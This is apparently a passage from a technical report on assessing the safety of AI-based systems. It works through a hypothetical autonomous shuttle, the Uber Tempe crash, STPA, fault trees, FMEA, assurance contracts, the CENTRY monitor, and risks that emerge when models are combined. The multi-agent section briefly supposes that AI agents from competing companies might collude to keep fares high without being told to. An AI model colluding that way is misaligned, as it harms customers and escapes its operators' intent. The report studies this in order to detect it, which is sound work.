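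The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but it also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a form of over-reliance. An assessor should therefore have treated operator distraction as foreseeable.

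In STPA terms, the control loop between Uber and its operators was broken. Uber's procedures served as commands, and its cameras recorded the operators and so provided a source of feedback, but Uber rarely used the recordings to check whether operators followed the procedures. Its process model could therefore include an attentive operator long after the operator had stopped paying attention. A second loop was broken because the alert at 0.2 seconds reached the operator too late for her to use it.

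Knowing how the accident happened makes such connections much easier to find. The crash does not show that an STPA analyst would have found all of them beforehand, and the NTSB did not use the case to test STPA.

### Organisational controls

Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, while General Motors' affiliate Cruise used two. Uber had installed a tablet that made the driving system simpler to monitor. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the job less complex, but found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a safeguard.

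An analyst could write this staffing decision as an unsafe control action in which the company permits testing with one operator when the car's factory braking is inactive and nobody monitors the operator's attention. Without that context, the decision looks like an ordinary change to a staff schedule. Fortune also reported that the Uber unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, so it is unclear who would have been responsible for noticing this combination of conditions.

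After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's warning and braking systems available during automated driving. The last change suggests that engineers could overcome the incompatibility between Uber's and Volvo's systems. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This was the company's own estimate for a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different pedestrian.

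The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system with four elements. The shuttle's operating company could apply them as follows:

| Element | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Safety policy | A named manager decides whether a shuttle may run with a faulty radar brake. |
| Safety risk management | The company assesses the risk before it gives supervisors more shuttles to watch. |
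| Safety assurance | Someone checks control-room recordings every week and compares dispatch records with brake faults. |
| Safety promotion | Supervisors receive training and can report problems without fear of punishment. |

An assessor should ask for evidence that these controls work in practice. If the policy forbids running the shuttle without a working radar brake, the assessor can compare a month of maintenance records with the shuttle's journeys. A single journey during a recorded brake fault would show that the rule does not reliably keep the shuttle in the depot.

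### Differences between analysts

STPA depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. In the sepsis example, Rismani and colleagues drew two control diagrams for the same alarm. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, the doctor is at the top and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to use it, the alarm is above the doctor as a controller. The software is the same, but the first diagram has two main control actions and the second has three. An analyst who draws only the first might not consider that a late alarm could act as a late command.

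In that case, a hospital's rules would determine which diagram is correct. Analysts can also disagree about a single arrangement, as with the shuttle's zone check, and about which losses to include. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the findings, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds carry out the analysis and compare their lists. One researcher led all three of their case studies and colleagues reviewed the work, so we cannot tell from the study how much independent analysts would disagree.

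Comparing two independent lists can give a rough idea of what both analysts missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 loss scenarios for the shuttle, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first one's scenarios. If that analyst finds half of all scenarios, the total is:

N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the analysts have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 scenarios, which leaves about five still to be found. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the analysts work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Two analysts with the same training tend to overlook the same scenarios.

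The work also takes time. Rismani and colleagues' lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three stages of the text-to-image analysis, in addition to the interviews and the workshop. The insulin case required regular meetings with two specialists for more than half a year. A shuttle service can spend that long on an analysis, but an AI developer that changes its product every week may struggle to keep the analysis up to date. The developer could reduce the work by repeating only the parts of the analysis that a change affects.

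### No probability

Senczyszyn and colleagues describe STPA as a worst-case method. The analyst assumes that an unsafe control action will lead to the hazard and does not estimate how likely the scenario is. This prevents a team from dismissing a scenario early because someone guesses that it is rare, which helps with software errors that nobody has yet observed.

The analysis is less helpful when the operating company has to choose between improvements. The scenario with the crouching man and the one where a supervisor stops the wrong shuttle may each take up one line, although one could happen every month and the other once in ten years. Counting lines doesn't help either, because an analyst can split one scenario into five. If the company can afford either a second radar brake or another supervisor, it needs to know how often each scenario occurs, how often the existing controls would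 catch it and how severe the harm would be.

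## Combining the parts into one risk estimate

To choose between a second radar brake and another supervisor, the shuttle's operating company also needs to know how often its safeguards fail together. Engineers have long used two methods to work this out. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the failure of one part and follows its effects forward. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and traces it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

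### From a failed part to its effects

In an FMEA, engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each part can fail, which they call failure modes. For each failure mode they write down the immediate effect, the effect on the whole system, and anything that would limit the harm. Part of the shuttle's table might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Effect on the shuttle | What limits the harm |
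|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mud covers the lens. | The detector receives blurred images. | It does not brake for people. | Lens check, radar brake |
| Person detector | It misses a person in every image. | The zone check sends no stop signal. | It does not brake for that person. | Radar brake |
| Person detector | It reports a person who is not there. | The zone check sends a stop signal. | It brakes sharply, and passengers may fall. | A rule that requires detections in several images |
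| Radar brake | It loses power. | It cannot trigger. | None, until the detector misses someone. | Self-test before each journey |
| Brakes | They lose pressure. | They ignore every command. | It cannot stop. | Pressure warning |

The radar brake's row describes a hidden failure. The shuttle runs normally without this brake as long as the detector finds everyone, so only a self-test or an inspection would reveal the fault.

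Many companies also score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. A missed person might score 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 and a false alarm 4 × 9 × 5 = 180. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 10 is not two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4, and the two risks are not necessarily equal. The product can help engineers decide what to look at first, but it does not estimate the risk.

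A more serious limitation is that an FMEA normally considers one failure at a time. If the detector misses a person, the radar brake should respond, and if the radar brake fails, the detector should find people, so each failure looks tolerable on its own. No row covers both failures at once, although together they lead to a collision.

### From a collision back to its causes

A fault tree covers combinations of causes. The analyst writes the accident, such as "the shuttle hits a person in its lane", at the top and its causes below, joined by gates. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and an event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens.

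Let D mean that the detector misses the person, R that the radar brake does not respond, and B that the brakes themselves fail. The detector's side of the tree fails if D or B happens, and the radar's side fails if R or B happens. A collision requires both sides to fail:

(D or B) and (R or B) = B or (D and R)

The right-hand side lists the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. The shuttle has two: failed brakes alone, or a missed person together with a failed radar brake. The drawing shows two safeguards, but both act through one set of brakes. An engineer who calculated a failure probability for each safeguard and multiplied them would wrongly treat the brakes as if they had to fail twice.

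### When two safeguards share a cause

Suppose that 10,000 times a year the shuttle approaches someone who is in its lane and does not move away. The detector misses 1 in 1,000 of these people, and the radar brake fails 1 time in 100. Leave out the supervisor and the brakes themselves for now. If the two failures are independent, the expected number of collisions is:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year

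That is one collision every ten years. But the camera and the radar are both at the front of the shuttle, and wet snow can cover them both. Suppose 5% of the detector's misses have a cause that also disables the radar brake. Let p1 be the detector's miss rate, b the share of misses with a shared cause, and p2 the radar brake's failure rate in all other cases. The probability of a collision in one encounter is then:

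P = p1[b + (1 − b)p2] = 0.001 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01] = 0.0000595

Over 10,000 encounters, this gives about 0.6 collisions a year, or one every 20 months. A common-cause failure that accounts for one in twenty of the detector's misses makes collisions six times as frequent.

| Share of misses with a shared cause (b) | Collisions a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 2.1 |
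| 100% | 10 |

Separate tests of the two parts would probably not reveal the problem. With b at 5%, the shared cause occurs in only one encounter in 20,000, so it hardly changes the radar brake's overall failure rate of 1 in 100.

The formula also helps the company choose between a second radar brake and another supervisor. A second radar brake would fail in the same snow as the first. Even if the two radars were otherwise independent, collisions would fall only from 0.6 to 0.5 a year, or by about 16%. Another supervisor would do more good if they prevented more than 16% of the remaining collisions. A heated radar cover might be better than either. If it cut b from 5% to 1%, collisions would fall to 0.2 a year.

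A claim of redundancy therefore needs evidence about what the safeguards have in common, as well as a failure rate for each. In its risk models of nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components with a high potential to fail from the same cause. These components usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A camera and a radar are less likely to fail together because they work on different physical principles, but they are exposed to the same weather and may share a power supply and a technician.

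If two copies of the same detector receive the same image, both miss the same man, so b is 100%. The second copy prevents none of the ten collisions a year that would happen with one detector and no radar brake. An engineer who treated the copies as independent would multiply 0.001 by 0.001 and predict 0.01 collisions a year, which is a thousand times too low.

It is hard to measure b. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search nuclear plants' equipment failure reports for common-cause events and record them in a database that analysts use for their estimates. The shuttle company has no such history. Its detector misses about ten people a year, so if b were 5%, a shared cause would appear about once every two years. By the rule of three, the company would need about 60 misses without a shared cause to show that b is below 5%. That would take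 six years, and the company would probably have retrained the detector by then. The assessor should therefore report a range, such as 0.2 to 2 collisions a year for b between 1% and 20%, and list the shared causes that the engineers looked for.

Brake failures add to every figure in the table. If the brakes fail once in 100,000 encounters, they cause another 0.1 collisions a year, the same number that the detector and the radar brake would together cause if their failures were independent.

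Collisions are only one kind of harm. A lower detection threshold might cut collisions from 0.6 to 0.5 a year but raise passenger falls from 5 to 20. An assessor can weight each accident by its severity and add the results, but the total depends on how many falls count as one collision, so it is better to show the separate figures next to it.

### Khlaaf's objection

In 2023, Khlaaf argued that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI-based systems. In her account, engineers developed these methods for hardware, whose parts fail at random, for example when radiation makes a component malfunction. Engineers can measure how often such failures happen. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from design flaws and only a design change removes them. Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and she thinks trying to do so does little to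 uncover design flaws. She also objects that methods focused on failed parts do not account for failures that emerge in the whole system.

The example of the two identical detectors supports her argument. The prediction was a thousand times too low because the engineer treated a systematic fault as random. A hazard that arises without any failure, such as the lane change that forces another driver to brake, may not appear in an FMEA at all.

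Her objection is weaker when engineers use the same diagrams without probabilities. A collision still requires either failed brakes or two failed safeguards, whether the detector missed the man because of a faulty chip or too few dark coats in its training data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 *Fault tree handbook* covers both qualitative and quantitative evaluation, so this use of the method is established.

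An FMEA can also help with software faults. Khlaaf mentions a code error that produced a "not a number" value and caused uncontrolled acceleration. An engineer who had to fill in a row for "the software returns an invalid value" might have found that effect during the analysis.

Some evidence suggests that FMEA can reveal unexpected effects in systems controlled by software. Bombarda and Conti (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, modelled 13 realistic faults in an e-bike's control system and simulated their effects. For five of the faults, the effect differed from what the engineers expected. Engineers who had filled in the FMEA table from their expectations alone would have got those five effects wrong, which suggests that simulation is worth the effort. However, this is a single industrial case about motor control, with no trained model.

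Giving up probabilities also has a drawback. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from further quantitative analysis. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986, then began to make more use of fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment. NASA evidently concluded that qualitative methods were not enough, though this doesn't show that a calculation would have prevented the accident.

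Khlaaf prefers frameworks for whole systems, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, in which assessors rate each hazard by severity and probability. Assessors still have to decide how likely a hazard is, although a broad category is easier to defend than an exact failure rate.

Khlaaf's position is also more moderate than her summary suggests. In the body of her paper, she explains that engineers are meant to use FMEA within a broader framework that covers the system's behaviour. She adds that they use FMEA and fault trees to set reliability targets for control and instrumentation systems.

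That approach is reasonable for the shuttle. The engineers can draw the fault tree to find shared parts and dangerous combinations, and use measured failure rates for the brakes and the radar's electronics. They should use a range for the detector, whose failure rate is much harder to establish. STPA can then cover the unsafe commands that occur when nothing has failed.

### Assurance contracts

The DNV researchers McGeorge and Glomsrud developed their modular method after they tried and failed to build a single safety case for the navigation of an autonomous passenger ferry. The argument needed too many claims with too many complex dependencies. Several companies also shared responsibility for the ferry, and not all of them wanted to disclose every detail to the others. The researchers therefore split the argument into modules that assessors can examine separately.

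Most modules deal with an *assurance contract*:

K = (A, G)

A part's contract consists of a guarantee G about what the part does and the set A of assumptions it relies on about everything outside the part. The part satisfies its contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold. The other modules deal with *refinements*, the links between one part's guarantee and another part's assumption.

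For each contract, the assessor looks for a way the guarantee could fail even though every assumption is true. For each refinement, the assessor looks for a way one part could keep its guarantee while the assumption that depends on it is still false. Some contracts for the shuttle might be:

| Part | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | The lens is clean, and the light is within stated limits. | It reports each person in the danger zone at least once before the gap falls to 15 metres. |
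| Vehicle controller | The stop signal stays on while anyone is in the danger zone. | It applies the brakes for as long as the stop signal is on. |
| Radar brake | The radar cover is clean, the road is dry, and the speed is at most 10 metres per second. | It stops the shuttle before it reaches a solid object 20 metres ahead. |
| Operating company | Weather reports are accurate. | It limits the shuttle to 9 metres per second in rain. |

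The shuttle can hit the man who crouches to pick up his keys even if the detector and the vehicle controller both satisfy their contracts. The detector has reported him once, as guaranteed, but the controller's contract assumes that the stop signal will stay on. The engineers can either strengthen the detector's guarantee or redesign the controller so that it doesn't need this assumption. The radar brake's contract assumes a dry road, but the company runs the shuttle in rain, so the engineers also need a guarantee for wet roads at 9 metres per second.

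Contracts can also help an assessor look for common causes of failure. The detector's contract lists a clean lens as an assumption, the radar brake's contract lists a clean cover, and snow makes both assumptions false at once. An assessor has to compare the two contracts to notice this, and they do not show how often both assumptions fail together.

The method does not produce a single figure for risk. McGeorge and Glomsrud treat risk as uncertainty about whether the contracts hold, whether the links between them are valid, and whether the specifications are right. They reject numerical confidence scores for the argument because they know of no objective way to assign them. Engineers should use a model of the system to calculate any uncertain quantity in a guarantee, such as the distance between the ferry and other vessels. For the shuttle, the fault tree could be part of that model.

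McGeorge and Glomsrud also warn that contracts alone are not enough. Assessors also need a description of which part has authority over what, such as an STPA control diagram, because failures that emerge from the whole system would otherwise be very hard to find.

*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the ferry's collision avoidance. The ferry follows a fixed route and has to adjust its speed to keep a safe minimum distance from obstacles. One component estimates where the obstacles are, another plans the ferry's movements, and a positioning system carries them out. The planner's contract assumes that the planner receives all estimated data about obstacles "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy", but the published version gives no figure for that accuracy. As worded, the assumption could also be true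 when the sensors miss a kayak, because the planner would still receive every estimate that exists.

The researchers did not analyse the inside of the positioning system, because it had already been through assurance and had a good record. This saved much work on a ferry with thousands of components. But the new planner might send commands that the positioning system had rarely received before, so an assessor should check that the existing record covers them.

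The ferry project shows that engineers can write such contracts for a complex system and use them to find dependencies, but not that the method makes a ferry safer or finds more hazards than other methods. Glomsrud and colleagues report no safety measurements. They worked out the contracts only from the planner's point of view and left the contracts of other components for later. How to use the contracts to design simulation tests was still a research question. McGeorge and Glomsrud describe their paper as a report of practical experience.

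*Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels*, an earlier study of a passenger ferry, expressed contracts in a form that an automated theorem prover can check. Such a proof can show that the contracts fit together, but not that a real detector meets its guarantee, which the study leaves to simulation tests.

### CENTRY's sum of component risks

CENTRY is a proposed program that monitors an AI system in use and keeps updating an estimate of its risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm:

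R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) the harm it causes and p(ω) its probability. They then divide the total among datasets, hardware and models:

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

Each component has a risk budget, and the program intervenes when it estimates that a component has exceeded its budget. Banerjee and Raju state that adding the three components' risks does not imply that the components are causally independent, or that the system's behaviour is enough to identify each one's share. The assessor has to assign any risk that comes from an interaction to one of the three allocations, using whatever procedure they have adopted.

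For example, either a perfect detector or a perfect radar brake would prevent all of the shuttle's 0.6 collisions a year. If the assessor attributed to each part all the collisions it could have prevented, the total would be 1.2, twice the true figure. An even split of 0.3 each gives the right total, but an assessor who relied on it would wrongly expect 0.3 collisions a year to remain after the engineers had perfected the radar brake. A company could use such a split to track its total risk, but not to choose the most effective repair.

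In operation, CENTRY has access only to the system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the system's next behaviour, measures how far the actual behaviour differs from the prediction, and infers which component likely caused the difference. It can then change how the system uses that component.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medication. The assistant usually answers cautiously, but this time it confidently replies that two drugs need no special monitoring. CENTRY had assigned such a reply a probability of 4%, so the reply's "surprise" score is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2, which is above the alert threshold of 2.5. The program rates the data component at 0.977, above its limit of 0.3, while the hardware and model components are below their limits of 0.2. The program disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to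 agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. These changes lower the predicted data rating to about 0.02.

All these numbers are invented, including the ones that point to the data as the cause. The rating of 0.977 is the program's confidence that a hidden variable representing data risk is above zero, not a probability of harm, so adding the three ratings would not give R. A low surprise score also does not mean that the system is safe. If the shuttle's detector has always missed people in dark coats, CENTRY may learn that pattern and give new misses a low score.

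The program also needs enough observations to identify the right component. Banerjee and Raju derive a number that would be enough to tell which of two components has changed:

N ≥ (8/m²) × ln(7/δ)

In this formula, m is the size of the change relative to the noise in the observations, and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. If δ is 5%, 40 observations are enough when m is 1, but it takes about 4,000 when m is 0.1. The formula assumes that observations are independent, but successive images of the same street are not. It also assumes that the components affect behaviour in distinguishable ways. Poor training data and a weak model can both make the detector miss pedestrians, and more observations might never separate their effects.

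The three components leave out much of what matters in an accident. In the Tempe crash, the distracted operator, the deactivated Volvo brakes and Uber's staffing decision would have no component of their own. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their division is a limited first approximation and suggest adding human oversight, the conditions of use and interactions between components.

No experiment has yet shown that CENTRY works. The paper contains many mathematical guarantees, but each depends on conditions that an operator would have to confirm for a particular system, such as that the program's interventions reduce risk. Banerjee and Raju propose several tests, including one in which engineers disturb a single component and check whether only its rating changes. For the shuttle, engineers could install a weaker detector trained on the same images and run it on the same computer. Only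 the model's rating should then rise. If the data rating rose instead, the company might spend months collecting new images when it only needed to reinstall the old detector.

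## Behaviour that appears only when the parts run together

Fault trees, contracts and CENTRY cover only the parts and connections that someone has described. A system can also behave in ways that tests of its separate parts do not reveal, which engineers call emergent behaviour. In the earlier shuttle example, the detector lost the crouching man for half a second, and the vehicle controller released the brakes as its programmers intended. Neither event would have led to the collision without the other.

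Emergent behaviour has several causes, which need different tests. Parts that are each fair or reliable can form an unfair or unreliable system. A system's outputs can change its own later inputs. Improving one trained model can make another worse. AI agents can also affect one another in ways that don't appear when each runs alone.

### Fair parts, unfair system

Suppose two banks each use an AI model to approve loans, and every applicant applies to both. Each model approves half of the applicants from group A and half of those from group B, so an auditor who examines either model alone finds equal approval rates. For group A, the two models' decisions are independent, so 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of applicants get at least one approval. For group B, both models use the same credit file and their decisions always match, so only 50% of applicants get at least one approval.

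The auditor could test each model separately on a million applicants without finding this gap, because it depends on how often both banks reject the same person. The same arithmetic applies to the detector and the radar brake, which looked far safer together until an engineer accounted for snow covering both.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that a gap between two groups' acceptance rates can appear even when every decision is independent. In its example, everyone in group B has medium qualifications and a 75% chance of acceptance. Half of group A has high qualifications and always gets in, and the other half has low qualifications and gets in half the time. Both groups therefore have an acceptance rate of 75%. If everyone applies twice, 1 − 0.25² = 93.75% of group B get in at least once, but only (100% + 75%) / 2 = 87.5% of group A do.

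This gap is not necessarily unfair to anyone. The second application narrowed the difference between the most and least qualified people from 50 percentage points to 25, and it did not widen the difference between any two people. Dwork and Ilvento use the example to show that group averages can be misleading once systems combine. The banks are a more serious case, because half of group B cannot get a loan anywhere.

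Competition between systems can also cause unequal treatment. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement, and an employer's model bids for each of two equally qualified women 60% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for the first woman, a new mother, 50% of the time and for the second 10% of the time. Whenever the seller bids, it outbids the employer. The new mother sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the other woman with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, although the employer's model treated them identically.

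Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen with almost any two competing tasks, whatever rule decides between them. One remedy is to choose at random, before either model runs, which advertiser may bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, both women see the job advertisement 30% of the time. But the second woman now sees it less often than before, and the new mother sees it no more often.

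The proof shows that such combinations exist but doesn't show how common they are. Dwork and Ilvento do cite field research in which job advertisements meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that look unfair on their own can form a fair system. Tests of the parts alone therefore cannot justify a good or bad verdict on the whole system.

### Outputs that change later inputs

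Engineers call a test *closed-loop* if the system acts on its own outputs. When a model steers, for example, each turn of the wheel changes the next image it receives. A test on recorded data is *open-loop*, because the model's predictions don't change the recorded images.

Suppose the shuttle company wants to replace its fixed steering with a trained model and has two candidates. In an open-loop test on recorded images taken one metre apart, both have the same average error because each heading they give is wrong by 1°. The first model's errors alternate between left and right, so the shuttle stays within about 2 centimetres of its line. The second model's errors are always to the left, so the shuttle is 87 centimetres off its line after 50 metres if nothing corrects it. The second model also starts to receive images from positions that no careful driver reached, so its training data may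 contain no example of how to steer back.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well a steering model's errors on recorded driving predict its performance when it controls the car. They trained 45 models and tested them on recordings, then in a simulated town. Among the half with the lowest recorded errors, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a strength of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included two side-facing cameras, whose views are closer to what a car sees when it has turned away from its intended path.

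Two of the models had similar recorded errors but drove very differently. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A steady bias like the second shuttle candidate's probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because adding up errors over successive images did not predict driving any better.

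Researchers have since developed better open-loop measures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for recent models. They report that the older kind of measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had a rank correlation of −0.36 with driving score across seven models. The figures in their table give −0.14, but with so few models neither value is distinguishable from chance. The NAVSIM benchmark checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving score across eight models.

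That is encouraging, but eight models are a small sample, and a single model's driving score can vary by about 5 points from one run to the next. A model can also score well on NAVSIM despite a basic weakness. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM's recorded data, four of the models planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the same models drove in realistic simulators, they completed only 9–68%, even under a more lenient rule. Replays of the human drivers passed 88–100%, so the turns were possible. Collisions with other vehicles caused only about a tenth of the failures.

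Gao and colleagues then altered individual drives to find the cause. On turns that a model normally passed, they rotated the car by 4° at the entry to the junction. Three models then failed between a fifth and a third of those turns, although each was vulnerable to rotation in only one direction. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. On turns that a model had failed, they corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, which fixed about half of the turns. Corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed almost none.

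Gao and colleagues took a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training on recorded driving raised this to 51%, and further training in which the model drove and a teacher labelled the situations it got into raised it to 76%. After they trained it specifically to recover from deviations, it recovered from 23 of the 27 they introduced, compared with 14 for a model given equally long ordinary training. But it passed no more turns when it drove undisturbed, so testing only recovery would have made the extra training look successful.

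Other recent results conflict on whether models with lower error on recorded driving also drive better. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts a driving model to a simulator, one version trained for longer on recorded driving had the lowest path error in its group, but it also added the most scenes that scored zero because the model was at fault. *DriveE2E* (2025) found more agreement between the two measures. Of the five models it tested, the one with the largest error on recorded driving also drove worst, and two others did well on both measures. Its recordings contained more varied driving than an older dataset, which may be why they were more informative.

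Open-loop tests can also mislead because they leave out other parts of the vehicle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists the controller that carries out the plans as one reason open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a plan can score well even if it is hard for the controller to follow. The team behind that paper smoothed the plans before the controller received them and won a closed-loop driving competition. Part of the problem was therefore in the connection between the model and the controller, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

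### Improving one model and making another worse

Engineers can usually replace a module of conventional software without disturbing the rest, as long as the new module meets the same specification. A trained model has no complete specification, so other parts may come to depend on how it happens to behave, including its errors. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls this entanglement and summarizes it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It explains that if the typical values of one input to a model change, the importance of all the others may change too.

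Suppose the shuttle's detector reports everyone as 1 metre closer than they are, and the engineers train a second model to decide when to brake. That model learns to brake at a reported distance of 9 metres, which is really 10 metres and just enough to stop from full speed. The engineers then correct the detector, which would now do better in any test of distance. But the braking model still brakes at a reported 9 metres, which is now the true distance, so the shuttle hits a person in its path at about 3 metres per second.

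Retraining the braking model would solve this problem, but retraining doesn't always help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, study what they call *self-defeating improvements*. Let v be one model and w another that uses its output, and let ℓ be each model's error on its own test. Engineers replace v with a better model v′ and then retrain w, which becomes w′. The improvement is self-defeating if:

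ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v) but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w)

Wu and colleagues identify several causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The first model's test does not reward what the second model needs. | An image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, so the second model can no longer tell breeds apart. |
| The second model is too simple to use the better output. | It can separate two classes only with a straight line, but the more accurate output needs a curve. |
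| The second model has too few examples to learn from. | Six examples were enough for the old output but not for the new one. |
| Two models that feed a third become too similar. | The third model loses information that only one of them used to provide. |

Excessive similarity between models is especially dangerous when one serves as a backup for another. Suppose a camera model misses 10% of people and a thermal-imaging model misses 5%, and their misses are independent. Then 0.5% of people are missed by both. If engineers replace the camera model with one that misses only the same 5% of people that the thermal model misses, the share missed by both rises to 5%, even though the new camera model misses half as many people as the old one.

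Most of these examples are deliberately simple, but Wu and colleagues also report self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images. They acknowledge that a better first model often improves the models that depend on it.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, measured a similar effect in software agents that handle retail customers' requests. Each agent uses a language model for four steps: rewriting the request, making a plan, choosing a tool and writing a reply. To find the weakest step, the researchers replaced each step's output in turn with that of a stronger model and ran the later steps again. Tool choice contributed most to failures with all three language models they tried. They then added five examples of corrected mistakes to the instructions for one step at a time.

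| Language model | Change in failures after correcting tool choice | Change in failures after correcting request rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 |

The numbers are changes in a failure index, so positive values are worse. For comparison, the index averaged 1.87 when the agent's first action was correct and 4.69 when it was not. Correcting the worst step made two of the three agents worse. Correcting the rewriting step seemed to help, although no individual gain was statistically significant.

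Yoon and Kim suggest that the later steps had adapted to the usual errors in tool choice. The five examples may instead have made the tool choices worse. For Qwen3-32B, the model harmed most, the examples came from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. When the researchers inserted the stronger model's tool choices directly, the two agents they tested this way improved considerably, so the later steps could use better choices. The experiment is good evidence that engineers should test a repair on the whole system, but weaker evidence that entanglement caused the harm.

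Harmless changes can also cause damage when combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that keeps revising itself while in use. In one configuration, it adopted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. The balance between its two kinds of error then reversed, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not correct this. Testing each change separately covers none of the 120 possible combinations of two or more changes.

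A supplier can cause similar problems by updating a language model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines systems in which a language model judges whether documents are relevant to a search. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with version 3.5, the new model got wrong 4.8% of the judgements the old one had got right under one set of instructions, and 11.5% under another. When Qwen 2.5 was replaced with Qwen 3.0, the figure was 22.6%. The loss depended on the instructions as well as the model, so an assessor has to test the two together. A better average score can hide such losses, as with the retrained detector that missed fewer people overall but more wheelchair users.

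### Many agents at once

Suppose 20 shuttles can use either of two roads, and a software agent on each shuttle picks the road that had less traffic a minute ago. If 12 shuttles are on the north road and 8 are on the south road, all 20 agents choose the south road. A minute later, they all choose the north road. Each agent makes the correct choice for the data it has, and a test with one shuttle would show its agent avoiding traffic every time. Engineers could prevent this switching back and forth by letting each agent on the busier road switch only one time in six. On average, 2 of the 12 shuttles would then move, leaving 10 on each road.

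These agents fail to coordinate even though they all want the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes such miscoordination from conflict and collusion. Agents from two competing shuttle companies might conflict by blocking each other's stops. They might also collude by keeping fares high, even if nobody instructed them to. An assessor who looked only for coordination failures could miss the collusion, because colluding agents coordinate successfully.

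Driving tests provide some measurements of how interaction changes results. In NAVSIM, other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested model does. SafeDrive, one of the eight models in Wang and colleagues' comparison, had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third overall. It came fifth in a simulator where other vehicles reacted to it. Wang and colleagues think it drove so cautiously that it incurred penalties for slowness, and they warn that such caution can lead to deadlock in traffic.

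*iPad* (2025), which presents another driving model, reports that across 20 versions saved during training, those with better collision scores on recorded data tended to drive worse in simulation. Its developers suggest this may be because recorded traffic cannot react. Neither comparison isolated this cause, and both involved a single AI driver among simulated vehicles, so they provide little evidence about groups of AI agents.

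A group of agents can also magnify one agent's mistake. Suppose the agents on the 20 shuttles share a log of road closures, and each agent repeats any report it reads there. One agent mistakes a parked lorry for a closed road, and the other 19 repeat its report. The supervisor then sees 20 apparently independent warnings and takes an open road out of service. Testing one agent at a time would reveal at most one false report. An assessor should therefore test agents in realistic numbers and check every channel through which they can influence one another.

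### Simulation, trials, staged release and monitoring

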